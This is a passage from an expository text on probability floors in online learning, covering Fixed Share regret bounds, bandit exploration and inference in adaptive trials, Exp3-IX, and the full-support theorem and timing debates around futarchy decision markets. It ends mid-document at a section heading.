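The benchmark for Fixed Share is a sequence of experts chosen in hindsight. It divides the record into segments and follows one expert in each. The learner's total loss minus the benchmark's is called tracking regret. For log loss, T rounds and a benchmark that switches S times, Koolen and de Rooij give a bound equivalent to

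(S + 1) ln K + S ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − S) ln(1/(1 − α)).

The first term accounts for not knowing which expert is best in each of the S + 1 segments. The second adds a penalty for each switch, and the third adds a small penalty for each round without one. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes. In the two-expert example, with one switch in 2,000 rounds and α = 0.001, the bound is 10.3 nats, compared with a regret of 693 nats for plain Bayesian weighting.

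The table gives the bound, in nats, for ten experts and 10,000 rounds.

| Share α | No switches | 10 switches | 100 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3 | 118 | 1,155 |
| 0.001 | 12 | 104 | 933 |
| 0.01 | 103 | 172 | 793 |
| 0.1 | 1,056 | 1,101 | 1,506 |

The bound is smallest when the share α equals S/(T − 1), the fraction of rounds at which the benchmark switches. With ten switches in 10,000 rounds, α is about 0.001.

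A badly chosen share can keep adding to the learner's loss for as long as the learner runs. Koolen and de Rooij present a result by Monteleoni and Jaakkola that limits the extra loss over T rounds to T − 1 times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the best share and the share used. If the best share is 0.001, using 0.01 adds at most 0.0067 nats per round, while using 0.0001 adds at most 0.0014. When the best share has to be guessed, a share ten times too small therefore risks less extra loss than one ten times too large.

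Tracking regret also depends on the type of loss. Log loss is "mixable", meaning roughly that a learner can combine the experts' forecasts into one that does at least as well as a certain exponential average of their losses. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives tracking regret of order S ln(KT) for mixable losses and √(TS ln(KT)) for losses that are only bounded. With K = 10 experts, S = 10 switches and T = 10,000 rounds, these are about 115 and 1,070, ignoring constants.

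### Why the share follows from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule requires the share step if the best expert can change. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, derives the step from a model in which one expert is best in each round. With probability 1 − α the same expert stays best in the next round, and otherwise another takes its place. A learner with this model first uses the latest outcome to update its probabilities for which expert was best in this round. It then computes the probabilities for the next round, allowing for a switch. These are the two steps of Fixed Share, except that Bousquet's version gives the share only to the other experts.

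On this reading, B's weight of 0.001 is the probability that B will be best in the next round, not uncertainty about A's record over the past 1,000 rounds.

Fixed Share answers two objections to a fixed floor on hypotheses. The first is that the result depends on the order of the evidence. If the best expert can change, it should, because recent evidence should count for more. The second is that a bookmaker who knows about the floor can make a guaranteed profit. That bet fails against a Fixed Share learner because its probabilities all come from one prior over sequences of experts, which makes them consistent over time.

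This defense applies only to hypotheses whose truth can change. The moon's composition does not change between laboratory tests, so a permanent floor on the probability of Lindley's hypothesis that it is made of green cheese would still be an error.

If the model is true and α is the real switching rate, the learner's forecasts are exact conditional probabilities, and the floor does not harm calibration. If the rate is wrong, the forecast error depends on how much the experts disagree. Suppose A gives a disaster a probability of one in a million and B gives it one half. With a weight of 0.001 on B, the combined forecast is about 1 in 2,000. That is right if B's view has a 1 in 1,000 chance of applying now, but about 500 times too high if A is permanently right.

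The regret bound holds even if the model is false, because Koolen and de Rooij use the prior only to build the algorithm and assume nothing about where the data come from. But like the add-half guarantee, the bound covers only the total loss, so a learner can meet it while overstating the probability of every rare disaster.

### When the switching rate is unknown

One solution, analyzed by Koolen and de Rooij, is to shrink the share to about 1/t in round t, so that the learner needs no advance estimate of the switching rate. For ten experts, ten switches and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 128 nats, compared with 104 for the best fixed share. The floor keeps falling, but slowly enough that a late change does little harm. In round one million the share is about one in a million, and an expert that does twice as well as its rival in each round still recovers in about 20 rounds.

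If the share shrinks slightly faster than 1/t, so that the shares add up to a finite total, the method allows for the possibility that switching has ended for good. The regret bound then stops growing after the last switch. This suits a choice between simple and complex statistical models, because a simple model often predicts better when data are scarce, and a complex one may predict better from some later point on.

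A learner can also estimate the switching rate from the data, by starting with a prior over α and updating it. Bousquet shows that this adds at most ln 2 + ½ ln(T − 1) to the regret bound for log loss, or 5.3 nats for 10,000 rounds. The same bound applies to learning the probability of a yes-or-no event with the add-half rule, because each round either contains a switch or doesn't. The exact calculation takes time proportional to the square of T, because the learner must keep separate weights for every possible number of past switches. Monteleoni and Jaakkola reduced the work by running Fixed Share with about √T different rates and weighting them by their performance.

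These methods still rely on assumptions about the pattern of changes. Fixed Share assumes that a switch is equally likely in every round, but real changes may come in clusters. Koolen and de Rooij describe a version that models the time between switches instead. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) argues that no fixed rule is likely to suit every kind of change. It uses a learned policy to set how much weight to return and to which experts.

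### Going back to an expert that did well before

Fixed Share gives the same amount of weight back to an expert that has never done well as to one that led for years. If the world alternates between a few conditions, such as recession and growth, the learner must find the right expert from scratch each time. Yoav Freund asked whether a learner could do better when the best sequence uses only a small pool of experts. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) solved this problem in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*. Their algorithm mixes weights from earlier rounds into the current ones, so an expert that once had a large weight gets more of the redistributed weight.

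Suppose there are 1,000 experts and 100 switches, but only five experts are ever best. Picking one of the 1,000 for each of the 101 segments takes 698 nats. Identifying the five once and then picking among them for each segment takes about 190. However, Bousquet and Warmuth's bound counts the timing of the switches twice. Over 10,000 rounds, the second count adds about 560 nats, which is more than the memory saves, so the proven advantage requires far more experts or more frequent switches. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) tightens the bounds with a scheme in which the influence of old weights fades geometrically.

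Memory is harder to use when the learner chooses from a continuous range instead of a list, such as when it sets d numerical parameters. It could lay a fine grid over the range and treat each grid point as an expert, but the number of points can grow exponentially with d. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, study a class of losses for which the grid method has a regret of about md + k, where m is the number of settings in the pool and k is the number of switches. The best fast method they know of has a regret of about dk. They prove that even with two settings in the pool, every fast algorithm has a regret of at least about k√d on some problems. The proof assumes a standard conjecture about how hard it is to find a hidden pattern in a random network. With 100 parameters and 100 switches between two settings, the regret is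 about 300 for the grid method and 10,000 for the best known fast method, and the lower bound for fast algorithms is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Inflation, prediction intervals and portfolios

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, used Fixed Share to combine three forecasts of British inflation. One was based only on past inflation, another on a large set of economic statistics, and the third on the individual shop prices behind the official index. They set α to 0.02, the best share if the leading forecast changes about four times in their 215 months of data.

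The floor is higher for forecasts further ahead, because the learner applies the share step once for every month between the forecast and its target. By their formula, each expert's weight is at least about 0.7 percent for a forecast one month ahead, 7 percent for one year and 13 percent for two. The switching model implies this increase, since the best forecast has more time to change.

From 2015 to 2019, the forecast from past inflation was more accurate than the one from shop prices at all 24 horizons, from one month to two years. From 2020 to 2024, the shop-price forecast was more accurate at 23 of them. The combination was about as accurate as the past-inflation forecast in the first period, and its average error was 16 percent lower than that forecast's in the second. But adding the shop-price forecast to a combination of the other two reduced the error after 2020 by only 2.9 percent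 on average, so most of the gain did not come from the shop-price forecast.

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, used the same step to combine 343 ways of adjusting a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the next value 90 percent of the time. They set the share to 1/(2L), where L is the number of rounds over which they want the method to adapt. With L = 100, the share is 0.005 and each of the 343 has a weight of at least 1 in 69,000. In a simulation with abrupt changes, the combined intervals were about 2 percent narrower than those of a standard single method, with almost the same overall coverage. In the worst stretch of 500 rounds, though, the combined intervals covered 87.3 percent of values, compared with 88.8 percent for the single method.

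The share step can also cost money directly. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) uses Fixed Share to choose how much past data an investment strategy uses, and its regret bound includes the cost of changing the weights. With n options, the share step can add as much as 2α(1 − 1/n) to the total change in the weights each round. For ten options and α = 0.01, that is 0.018 per round, and the bound includes the cost of this change even when the best option stays the same.

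## Random exploration in trials and recommendation systems

A learner that combines forecasts observes what every source predicted, including sources with almost no weight, but a learner that chooses actions observes only the result of the action it took. Researchers call repeated choice of this kind among options of unknown value the bandit problem, after the slot machines in the earlier example. The options may also be headlines on a news site, doses in a drug trial or messages from a health app. In a contextual bandit, the learner also receives some information before each choice, such as a visitor's reading history or a patient's test results.

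### Epsilon-greedy learning

A greedy learner always takes the option with the highest average reward so far, so a little bad luck early on can make it settle permanently on a worse option. Suppose one slot machine pays $1 on 60 percent of plays and another pays $1 on 50 percent. A gambler tries each machine once. With a probability of 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, the better machine pays nothing and the worse one pays. The better machine's average is then zero and the other's will always be above zero, so a greedy gambler never plays the better machine again.

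Epsilon-greedy learning prevents this by choosing uniformly at random with a small probability e and greedily otherwise. With a constant e, the gambler forgoes some reward forever, as in the earlier example with ten machines, but the gambler can shrink e over time. The table uses the same ten machines, one of which pays 50 cents more on average than the other nine, and counts only the reward lost to random plays.

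| Share of random plays in round t | Cost of 10,000 plays | Cost of 1,000,000 plays | Random plays of each machine in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $450 | $45,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/t^(1/3) | $313 | $6,750 | 1,500 |
| 1/t^(1/2) | $89 | $899 | 200 |
| 200/t (1 until round 200) | $442 | $856 | 190 |
| 1/t | $4 | $6 | 1.4 |

The cost per play falls towards zero with any of the shrinking shares. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer proved in 2002 that with a share proportional to 1/t, total regret can grow only logarithmically with the number of plays. But the multiplier must be large enough, and the minimum depends on the gap between the best machine and the next best, which the gambler doesn't know. The cost in the last row seems low only because the table assumes that the gambler plays the best machine whenever the choice isn't random. After one or two random plays of each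 machine, the gambler may well be wrong about which is best.

### Confidence intervals that miss the truth

The people who run a trial usually want to choose a good treatment and also to learn how well each treatment works, including the ones the learner rejected. The variance formula for inverse-probability weighting implies that estimates become very noisy when a treatment's probability of being assigned is tiny. The usual confidence intervals can also fail, because they rely on averages over many observations and a rejected treatment may have only one or two.

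In *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a probability floor in simulated drug trials. Each trial had 200 patients and compared a placebo with three doses. The first 24 patients got treatments at random with equal probability. After that, the program used Thompson sampling, which assigns each treatment with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. They raised any probability that fell below a set minimum. They ran 1,000 trials for each setting.

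They recalculated a confidence interval for each dose's effect after every patient from the 80th on. The intervals were designed so that, for each dose, the chance of any of them missing the true effect was at most 1.7 percent. The table gives the results for the medium dose when the drug had a strong effect. The second column gives the expected number of later patients assigned to a treatment whose probability stays at the minimum throughout. The last column is for a version of the program that accounts for safety as well as effectiveness.

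| Minimum probability | Expected later patients at the minimum | Trials with a miss, effectiveness only | Trials with a miss, effectiveness and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 65% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 49% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 8.8 | 9% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 17.6 | 2% | 3% |

Even for the best dose, the intervals missed the true effect in 61 percent of trials at the lowest floor. This is probably because the trial measures each effect against the placebo, and a program based only on effectiveness soon stops assigning patients to it. Weighing safety helped because it spread patients more evenly over the treatments. A longer random phase at the start was a poor substitute for the floor. Extending that phase from 24 to 56 patients lowered the miss rate for the medium dose only from 65 to 59 percent at a floor of 0.005.

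Kanrar and colleagues recommend assigning each treatment with a probability of at least 0.1. With four treatments, the favored one then has a probability of at most 0.7, so at least 30 percent of later patients get a treatment estimated to be worse. Equal randomization would give 75 percent of them such a treatment.

A much longer experiment can have the same problem if its floor is low enough. *Kernel Treatment Effects with Adaptively Collected Data* (Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton, 2026) simulates two treatments with identical effects. The learner chooses evenly for 15 rounds, then gives whichever treatment looks better a probability of 0.999 for the remaining 685. The other treatment is chosen 0.7 times on average in those rounds, and in half the runs it is never chosen. When it is chosen, its result gets a weight of 1,000. Over 500 runs, the results of a standard test clearly depart from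 the bell curve the test assumes, even though the analysts know every probability exactly.

### Floors that shrink over time

A shrinking floor can still support valid confidence intervals if it shrinks slowly enough. In *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, Guo and Xu (2026) study floors of the form c/t^a, where t is the round number and c and a are constants. They prove that inverse-probability weighting gives estimates with the usual bell-shaped errors for 0 ≤ a < 1, if the learner's probabilities settle into a regular pattern. For learners that ignore context, any a with 0 < a < 1 also makes the regret per round fall towards zero.

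Valid intervals may still be too wide to be useful. When an option's probability stays at the floor, the expected number of tries grows like T^(1−a) over T rounds, and the error shrinks with the square root of that number. Halving the error takes 4 times as many rounds if a is 0, 8 times if a is 1/3, 16 times if a is 1/2, and about a million times if a is 0.9.

Testing whether two treatments differ in any way, such as in how much their effects vary from patient to patient, needs a higher floor than testing whether they differ on average. Zenati and colleagues' test for any difference has to estimate how noisy each observation is from data that the learner gathered with different probabilities. Their proof requires a to be below 1/3 for that step.

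Even with a fixed floor, estimation errors may not follow the usual bell curve. Guo and Xu give an example with two actions and a context that equals −4 or 1 with equal probability. The first action has an average reward of 1/2 and the second 1/12, whatever the context, but the learner wrongly assumes that each action's reward is proportional to the context. If it has mostly tried the first action when the context was 1, it infers a positive slope. It then predicts a negative reward when the context is −4 and avoids the action there, which keeps the slope positive. The opposite pattern sustains itself in the same way. Either way, the learner prefers the worse action in one of the two contexts.

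In 2,500 runs of 10,000 rounds each, with no probability below 0.01, the pattern the learner settled into depended on chance results in the early rounds. The weighted estimates were still centered on the right value, but their errors did not follow a bell curve. Guo and Xu recommend rules whose probabilities change gradually with the predicted rewards, because a rule that switches abruptly to whichever option looks best can turn a small early difference into a lasting one.

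They also give reasons for keeping a fixed floor when the learner uses context. If the learner's model of rewards is wrong, reducing exploration may not bring it closer to the best policy, and analysts lose data that would help them find the mistake. A fixed floor also helps if researchers think of new questions after the study or if conditions change. Suppose one of the ten slot machines improves after a million plays. With a constant e of 0.1, the gambler picks it at random about once in 100 plays. With an exploration share of 200/t, this happens about once in 50,000 plays.

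### Setting the floor with a power calculation

Study planners can calculate how large the floor needs to be if they know what they want to detect. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) does this for micro-randomized trials, in which an app repeatedly decides at random whether to send each participant a message and which one. People get used to frequent messages and respond better after a break, so the model gives each participant a state that changes over time.

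The planners choose the smallest effect they want to detect, Δ, and the chance of detecting it, called the statistical power. In a simplified form, the minimum probability for each option is

(1/T) × [(1 + A)/(1 − A) + 2σ²z²/(NΔ²)].

T is the number of decisions per participant, N is the number of participants, and σ² is the variance of a single result. A is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how slowly a participant's state changes. The value of z depends on the error rates the planners accept. With three options, an overall false alarm rate of 5 percent and an overall power of 80 percent, z is about 3.24.

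Suppose A is 0.5, σ is 1.5 and Δ is 0.5. With 15 participants and 90 decisions each, the floor is 17 percent. With 150 participants, it falls to 4.7 percent. Adding more participants cannot bring it below 3.3 percent, because the analysts must estimate each person's starting state, which takes the equivalent of three observations per option from every participant.

The floor needed to detect a given effect falls in proportion as the study gets longer. With 15 participants and 900 decisions each, it is 1.7 percent. By Li and colleagues' bound, the floor overrides the algorithm on at most about 31 decisions per participant, whether the study has 90 decisions or 900. A floor that stays constant throughout a study therefore need not override more decisions in a longer one, if the planners know the length in advance and want to detect the same effect.

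In simulations with three options, two algorithms met the power target only with the floor. Choosing uniformly at random gave the highest power but also the most regret. The pattern was the same in a simulation based on a real trial that sent office workers prompts to stand or walk.

Li and colleagues note that a fixed floor can be too cautious once enough evidence has accumulated, and they suggest lowering it as estimates become more precise. They also suggest a lower floor for burdensome or risky messages, which reduces statistical power. That is reasonable when a message is merely annoying, but a lower floor still allows mistakes that cannot be undone.

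### Balancing accuracy against reward

A power calculation sets a required accuracy without limiting regret. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) instead combines accuracy and regret in a single score. The score adds the typical errors in the estimated averages of all the options to the average regret per round. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets how much accuracy matters.

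Consider one rejected option that gets a share x of N rounds. If its results have standard deviation σ and its average reward is Δ below the best, it adds about

λσ/√(Nx) + (1 − λ)Δx

to the score. The first term is the estimation error, which falls as x rises, and the second is the regret. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share:

x = [λσ/(2(1 − λ)Δ)]^(2/3) × N^(−1/3).

The option should therefore get a number of tries proportional to N^(2/3). Its error and its regret per round then both shrink like N^(−1/3).

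Suppose the best option succeeds 75 percent of the time and the rejected one 50 percent, and accuracy and reward have equal weight. The factor in square brackets is then 1. In 1,000 rounds, the rejected option should get 100 tries, which gives a typical error of 0.05 and lowers the average reward by 0.025 per round. In a million rounds, it should get 10,000 tries, which gives a typical error of 0.005 and lowers the average reward by 0.0025 per round. A thousand times as much data therefore makes both the error and the loss of reward per round ten times smaller. No algorithm that has to learn the averages as it goes can be expected to improve on this rate, because the calculation already assumes that σ and Δ are known.

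The simplest of the paper's three algorithms explores at random with probability c/t^(1/3) in round t and otherwise follows any standard reward-seeking method. It achieves the N^(−1/3) rate without knowing σ or Δ. This schedule is exactly at the limit, which Zenati and colleagues' proof excludes, so the best compromise for learning averages may leave too little data for their broader test.

The right rate is also a poor guide to how well a method does in a study of ordinary size. Lin and colleagues compared their algorithms on eight options over 1,000 rounds, weighting accuracy and reward equally. Lower values are better in every column.

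| Method | Total estimation error | Average regret | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed shares, with full knowledge | 1.99 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| Best shares, re-estimated as data arrive | 1.89 | 1.01 | 1.45 |
| Exploration of order 1/t^(1/3), tuned to the data | 1.75 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| Equal shares | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.77 |
| Exploration of 1/t^(1/3), untuned | 3.10 | 0.45 | 1.78 |

The untuned schedule did no better than equal shares. It made only about 150 random choices, or 19 per option, which kept regret low but left large errors. The two methods that adjust exploration to the estimated noise and gaps did much better.

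When some options are noisier than others, sampling the noisier ones more often can give more accurate estimates overall than sampling all options equally. If one of four options has five times the standard deviation of the others, sampling each in proportion to its standard deviation cuts the total squared error by 43 percent. But the learner first has to estimate the standard deviations. In simulations with 500 observations, estimating them from two tries of each option more than doubled the total squared error compared with equal sampling, while using seven tries of each reduced it by 32 percent. An early estimate that is far too low can give an option a tiny probability of being sampled, which makes the final estimate of its average unreliable.

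### Exploring by accident

A learner judged only on its reward may not need deliberate exploration. Alberto Bietti, Alekh Agarwal and John Langford compared contextual bandit algorithms in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, first released in 2018. They turned more than 500 classification datasets into bandit problems, in which the learner picks a label for each example and is told only whether that label was right. The best method overall favored options whose value was uncertain, but a purely greedy learner was a surprisingly close second.

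Varied contexts can keep a greedy system from getting stuck like the gambler. A greedy news site shows sport to visitors who seem to like sport and politics to those who seem to like politics. Because visitors differ, every topic looks best for somebody, so the site gathers data on all of them without choosing at random.

This works only if the learner's model can use the variety. The context also varied in Guo and Xu's example, yet their learner settled on the worse action half the time, despite a floor. A greedy learner also takes every action with a probability of 0 or 1, so analysts cannot use inverse-probability weighting to estimate what would have happened if the site had shown politics to the sports fans.

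### Exp3 and implicit exploration

Exp3, a bandit algorithm that Auer and colleagues introduced in their paper on nonstochastic bandits, has a guarantee that holds even if an adversary sets the rewards. It uses past results to weight the options, converts the weights to probabilities, and mixes those probabilities with a uniform distribution. For ten options and 10,000 rounds, their setting for the mixing rate makes about 3.7 percent of choices uniformly at random.

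Later researchers found that a version of Exp3 keeps its guarantee on average regret without the uniform mixing. But an average over many runs can hide a few very bad ones. Guarantees that held with high probability in a single run still relied on forced exploration, and many researchers believed that they had to. In 2015 Gergely Neu proved otherwise in *Explore no more*. His version, Exp3-IX, describes results as losses between 0 and 1 and repeats three steps:

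1. Give each option the weight exp(−ηL), where L is its total estimated loss so far. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights to get the option's probability p.
2. Choose an option at random with these probabilities and observe its loss ℓ.
3. Add ℓ/(p + γ) to the total for that option, and nothing to the others.

If γ were zero, the third step would be ordinary inverse-probability weighting. For ten options and 10,000 rounds, Neu's settings make η about 0.0068 and γ half that, 0.0034. Suppose the learner chooses an option that had a probability of 0.0001 and observes a loss of 1. Ordinary weighting would estimate the loss as 10,000 and multiply the option's weight by about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, so the learner would almost certainly never choose it again, even if it later became the best. Exp3-IX estimates the loss as 286 and multiplies the weight by 0.14. Because η is twice γ, no single result can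 cut a weight by more than a factor of about 7.4.

The loss estimates are too low on average. An option that always has a loss of 1 but is chosen with probability 0.0001 gets an average estimated loss of 0.029 per round instead of 1. Rarely chosen options therefore look better than they are, and the learner chooses them more often than it otherwise would. Neu called this implicit exploration.

The effect resembles a probability floor that is lower when the best option loses less often, so the learner explores least when that option is nearly perfect. Suppose the best option loses 25 percent of the time and a rejected one loses 50 percent. If the rejected option's probability falls below γ, its average recorded loss falls below the best option's, so its probability tends to rise again. It therefore hovers around 0.0034, close to the floor of 0.0037 in the original Exp3. If the best option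 loses only 5 percent of the time, the level is about 0.0004. If the best option never loses, there is no such level, and the rejected option's probability can fall toward zero.

Neu proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over T rounds is at most

2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT/ln K) + 1) ln(2/δ).

For ten options and 95 percent probability, this is about 2,450 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.24 per round. Over a million rounds, it is 0.024 per round. The guarantee covers only the learner's losses, so it doesn't ensure that anyone can estimate a rejected option's value. With two options and a million rounds, γ is about 0.0004. An option that loses 50 percent of the time, while the best loses 25 percent of the time, would then settle at about 400 tries per million rounds, compared with the recommended 10,000 from Lin and colleagues' calculation for the same two options.

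### Analyzing an experiment that had no floor

Better analysis can make up for some of the missing exploration. In *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) use simulation to test claims about an option's average. To test whether the average is 0.5, they simulate many experiments in which it is 0.5 and the learner follows the same rule as in the real experiment. They reject 0.5 if the average observed in the real experiment would be extreme among the simulated ones. The confidence interval contains every value they don't reject.

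The simulation-based test works for several common designs that give an option a probability of zero in some rounds, such as trying two options equally for half the experiment and then using only the better one. The simulation also needs averages for the other options, and using the observed averages can make the test unreliable. Cho and colleagues deliberately set these averages too high and prove that this controls the false-alarm rate in long experiments. In their tests, the intervals were up to 50 percent narrower than those from existing methods, with the largest gains for options the learner had not favored.

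The analysts must know the learner's rule exactly, and the number of times each option is tried must keep growing as the experiment gets longer. Algorithms with the lowest possible regret barely meet the second condition, because they try a rejected option a number of times proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million raises that number by half and reduces the estimation error by only 18 percent. This doesn't matter to a news site that only wants clicks. If a drug trial has to report on every dose, its planners need to set a probability floor or a fixed number of patients per dose for that purpose.

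## Decision markets that must sometimes choose at random

When an organization pays for forecasts of what would happen under each of its options, it can check only the forecast for the option it chooses, just as a drug trial produces data only on the doses given.

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on the result of each option. The prices guide the choice, and the organizer refunds all bets on the options not chosen. Hanson calls government by this method futarchy. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter article from the prediction market Manifold, explains that a democratic process would set the goals and markets would decide which policies are most likely to achieve them.

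### Why a false forecast can pay

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who must hire one of two developers, A and B. The market gives A a 60 percent chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80 percent chance. One trader agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70 percent.

Suppose the market pays traders $1,000 times the improvement they make in the Brier score. Raising A's figure to 70 percent earns $70 if A finishes on time and loses $130 if not, an average gain of $10 if the trader is right. But the manager will still hire B, which cancels the bet on A. The trader does better by also pushing B's figure down to 65 percent, so that the manager hires A. The trader then expects to gain $10 on A and loses nothing on the false forecast about B, because the manager cancels that bet. But the trader's own estimate is that A is 10 percentage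 points less likely than B to finish on time.

The trick fails if a later trader who knows that B's figure should be 80 percent raises it again for a profit. The danger is therefore greatest just before the market closes or when few people are well informed.

### The full-support theorem

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can strictly reward honest forecasts if and only if the organizer chooses at random and gives every option a probability above zero, a condition called full support. "Strictly" means that an honest forecast has a higher expected payment than any other, whatever the final prices are.

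Full support is necessary because no payment can depend on the result of an option that has no chance of being chosen. If two traders disagree only about such an option, the same forecast is best for both, but it can be honest for at most one of them. Traders inside a logical inductor have the same problem with actions that an agent never takes.

Full support is also sufficient, because the organizer can divide each payment by the probability of the option it chose, a method called inverse-probability weighting. The average payment is then the same as if the organizer had tried every option and settled every bet. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the organizer to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will work equally hard on every question if any of them might be graded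 and those less likely to be graded carry more weight.

Suppose the manager has a 99 percent chance of hiring the favorite, B, and a 1 percent chance of hiring A. Payments on A must then be 100 times as large. The trader who raises A's figure to 70 percent has a 0.7 percent chance of winning $7,000, a 0.3 percent chance of losing $13,000 and a 99 percent chance of getting nothing. The average gain is still $10, but its standard deviation is $922, compared with $92 if the manager were certain to hire A. Lying about B no longer helps, because pushing B's figure down to 65 percent loses $22.50 on average, whichever developer becomes the favorite.

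The proof assumes that traders care only about their average winnings. Many people would refuse to risk $13,000 for an average gain of $10, so a market with correct incentives could attract few traders. The theorem also assumes that traders have no personal stake in the decision. It covers each forecast separately, so someone who trades several times may still gain by misleading others first and correcting them later, as in an ordinary prediction market.

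Full support requires only that every option have some chance of being chosen, but an organizer with a limited budget also needs a minimum probability. The organizer divides payments by the chosen option's probability, so if that probability can get arbitrarily close to zero, there is no limit on what the organizer might owe. Chen and colleagues calculate the minimum by dividing the largest unscaled payment on an option by the budget. If that payment is $1,000 and the budget is $100,000, the minimum is 1 percent. With a budget of $5,000, it is 20 percent, which is impossible if there are more than five such options.

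Because of the floor, the manager hires developer A 1 percent of the time, which lowers the average chance of finishing on time by only 0.1 percentage points. The harder problem is keeping the promise to follow the random draw. Chen and colleagues call it "simply not credible" that a manager would risk hiring the slower developer just to run the market properly. If traders expect the manager to ignore an unwelcome draw, they have the same reasons to lie as they would without the floor.

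### Who bears the risk

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows that the organizer can shift the risk without changing anyone's average payment. In its example, a trader raises the forecast for one option from 50 to 88 percent and for a second from 50 to 73 percent. The table gives the largest possible losses if the second option has a 1 percent chance of being chosen and each security pays $1 before scaling.

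| Design | Trader's largest loss | Organizer's largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores divided by the probability | $62 | $38 |
| Trader buys securities | $2 | $98 |
| Trader sells securities | $99 | $1 |

The design most familiar to traders is one in which they buy securities and can lose only what they pay. But the organizer cannot know its largest possible loss in advance, because traders may buy any number of securities on an unlikely option.

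An outside insurer could take on this risk. For $1, it would promise to pay $100 if the organizer chooses the 1 percent option, whatever the result. The insurer would only need to trust that the draw is fair, so it wouldn't need an opinion about the options. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggests paying 1,000 times as much 0.1 percent of the time and argues that insurance against a random draw should be cheap. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for.) An organization with 1,000 questions could avoid insurance by settling the bets on only one, picked at random. Traders could then use the same money in all 1,000 markets, since they can lose it in only one.

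### The dispute over futarchy

Prices can mislead even if nobody lies. A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagines an election whose winner has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack. Other events affect both the vote and the risk, so the probability of an attack is 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins. A market would price the two outcomes differently, and voters who followed it would choose Bush even though electing him would not reduce the risk.

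The blogger Dynomight made a similar argument in 2022, and in June 2025 called the problem futarchy's "fundamental flaw". The 2025 version uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41 percent chance of being one that always lands tails. For each coin, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. One day before the market closes, the organizer reveals which kind of coin B is. At the close, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other.

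Coin A is the better choice for anyone who must choose before learning whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails, but contracts on B are worth more. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organizer flips it, and the buyer gets $1. If it always lands tails, its price collapses and the buyer gets a refund. Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran this market, and the price of B rose to about 90 cents.

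The high price does no harm here because everyone knows by the time the market closes whether B always lands heads, and the organizer flips B only if it does. The chance of heads is therefore 84 percent, the highest achievable.

Dynomight then described a version in which the market is equally likely to close before or after the reveal. A buyer of B gets a refund only if the reveal comes first and shows that B always lands tails, which has a probability of 20.5 percent. B lands heads in about 74 percent of the remaining cases, so a fair price is about 74 cents. If the market closes first, the organizer flips B, the worse coin. This mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. If A landed heads 70 percent of the time, B would still have the higher price, and the mistake would lower the chance of heads by 11 points.

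One remedy Dynomight proposes in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) is for the organizer to commit to occasionally picking a coin at random and to settle bets only on those occasions. The reveal then no longer affects which bets count, so before the reveal B is worth 59 cents and A 60.

In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices are badly biased in both coin markets. He blames the bias on new information that arrives after traders set prices but before the organizer decides. He recommends letting people with inside information trade and announcing the time of a decision just before making it. An organizer unsure when to decide could run a new market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options. Hanson agrees that random decisions also work. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he notes that randomly dropping a change the organizer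 was going to make does much less harm than randomly making one it had rejected. But the theorem implies that if rejected changes have no chance of adoption, the market cannot strictly reward honest forecasts about them.

Dynomight's example shows that a decision market can choose the worse option even when every trader is honest and well informed. Hanson's reply shows that this particular error depends on timing, which an organizer can often control. The Manifold article takes a similar view and compares the coin market to gerrymandering, a real defect that careful design can limit. It notes that the example requires known odds, a scheduled reveal and a market that settles automatically on its own prices.

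Better timing does not solve the problem Chen and colleagues raised, however. In the example of the two developers, no new information arrives, and the last trader still profits from lying. Hanson's remedies therefore make prices more informative without making honesty strictly the best policy. Whether that matters in practice depends on how quickly other traders correct a false price, which neither side measured.

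Manifold users also used futarchy to play rock-paper-scissors. Before each round, their opponent secretly committed to a move, and for each of the three moves, traders bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played that move. Manifold played the move with the highest price and won the best-of-seven match 4–3. A player choosing moves at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is little evidence about futarchy.

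### Asking only for a recommendation

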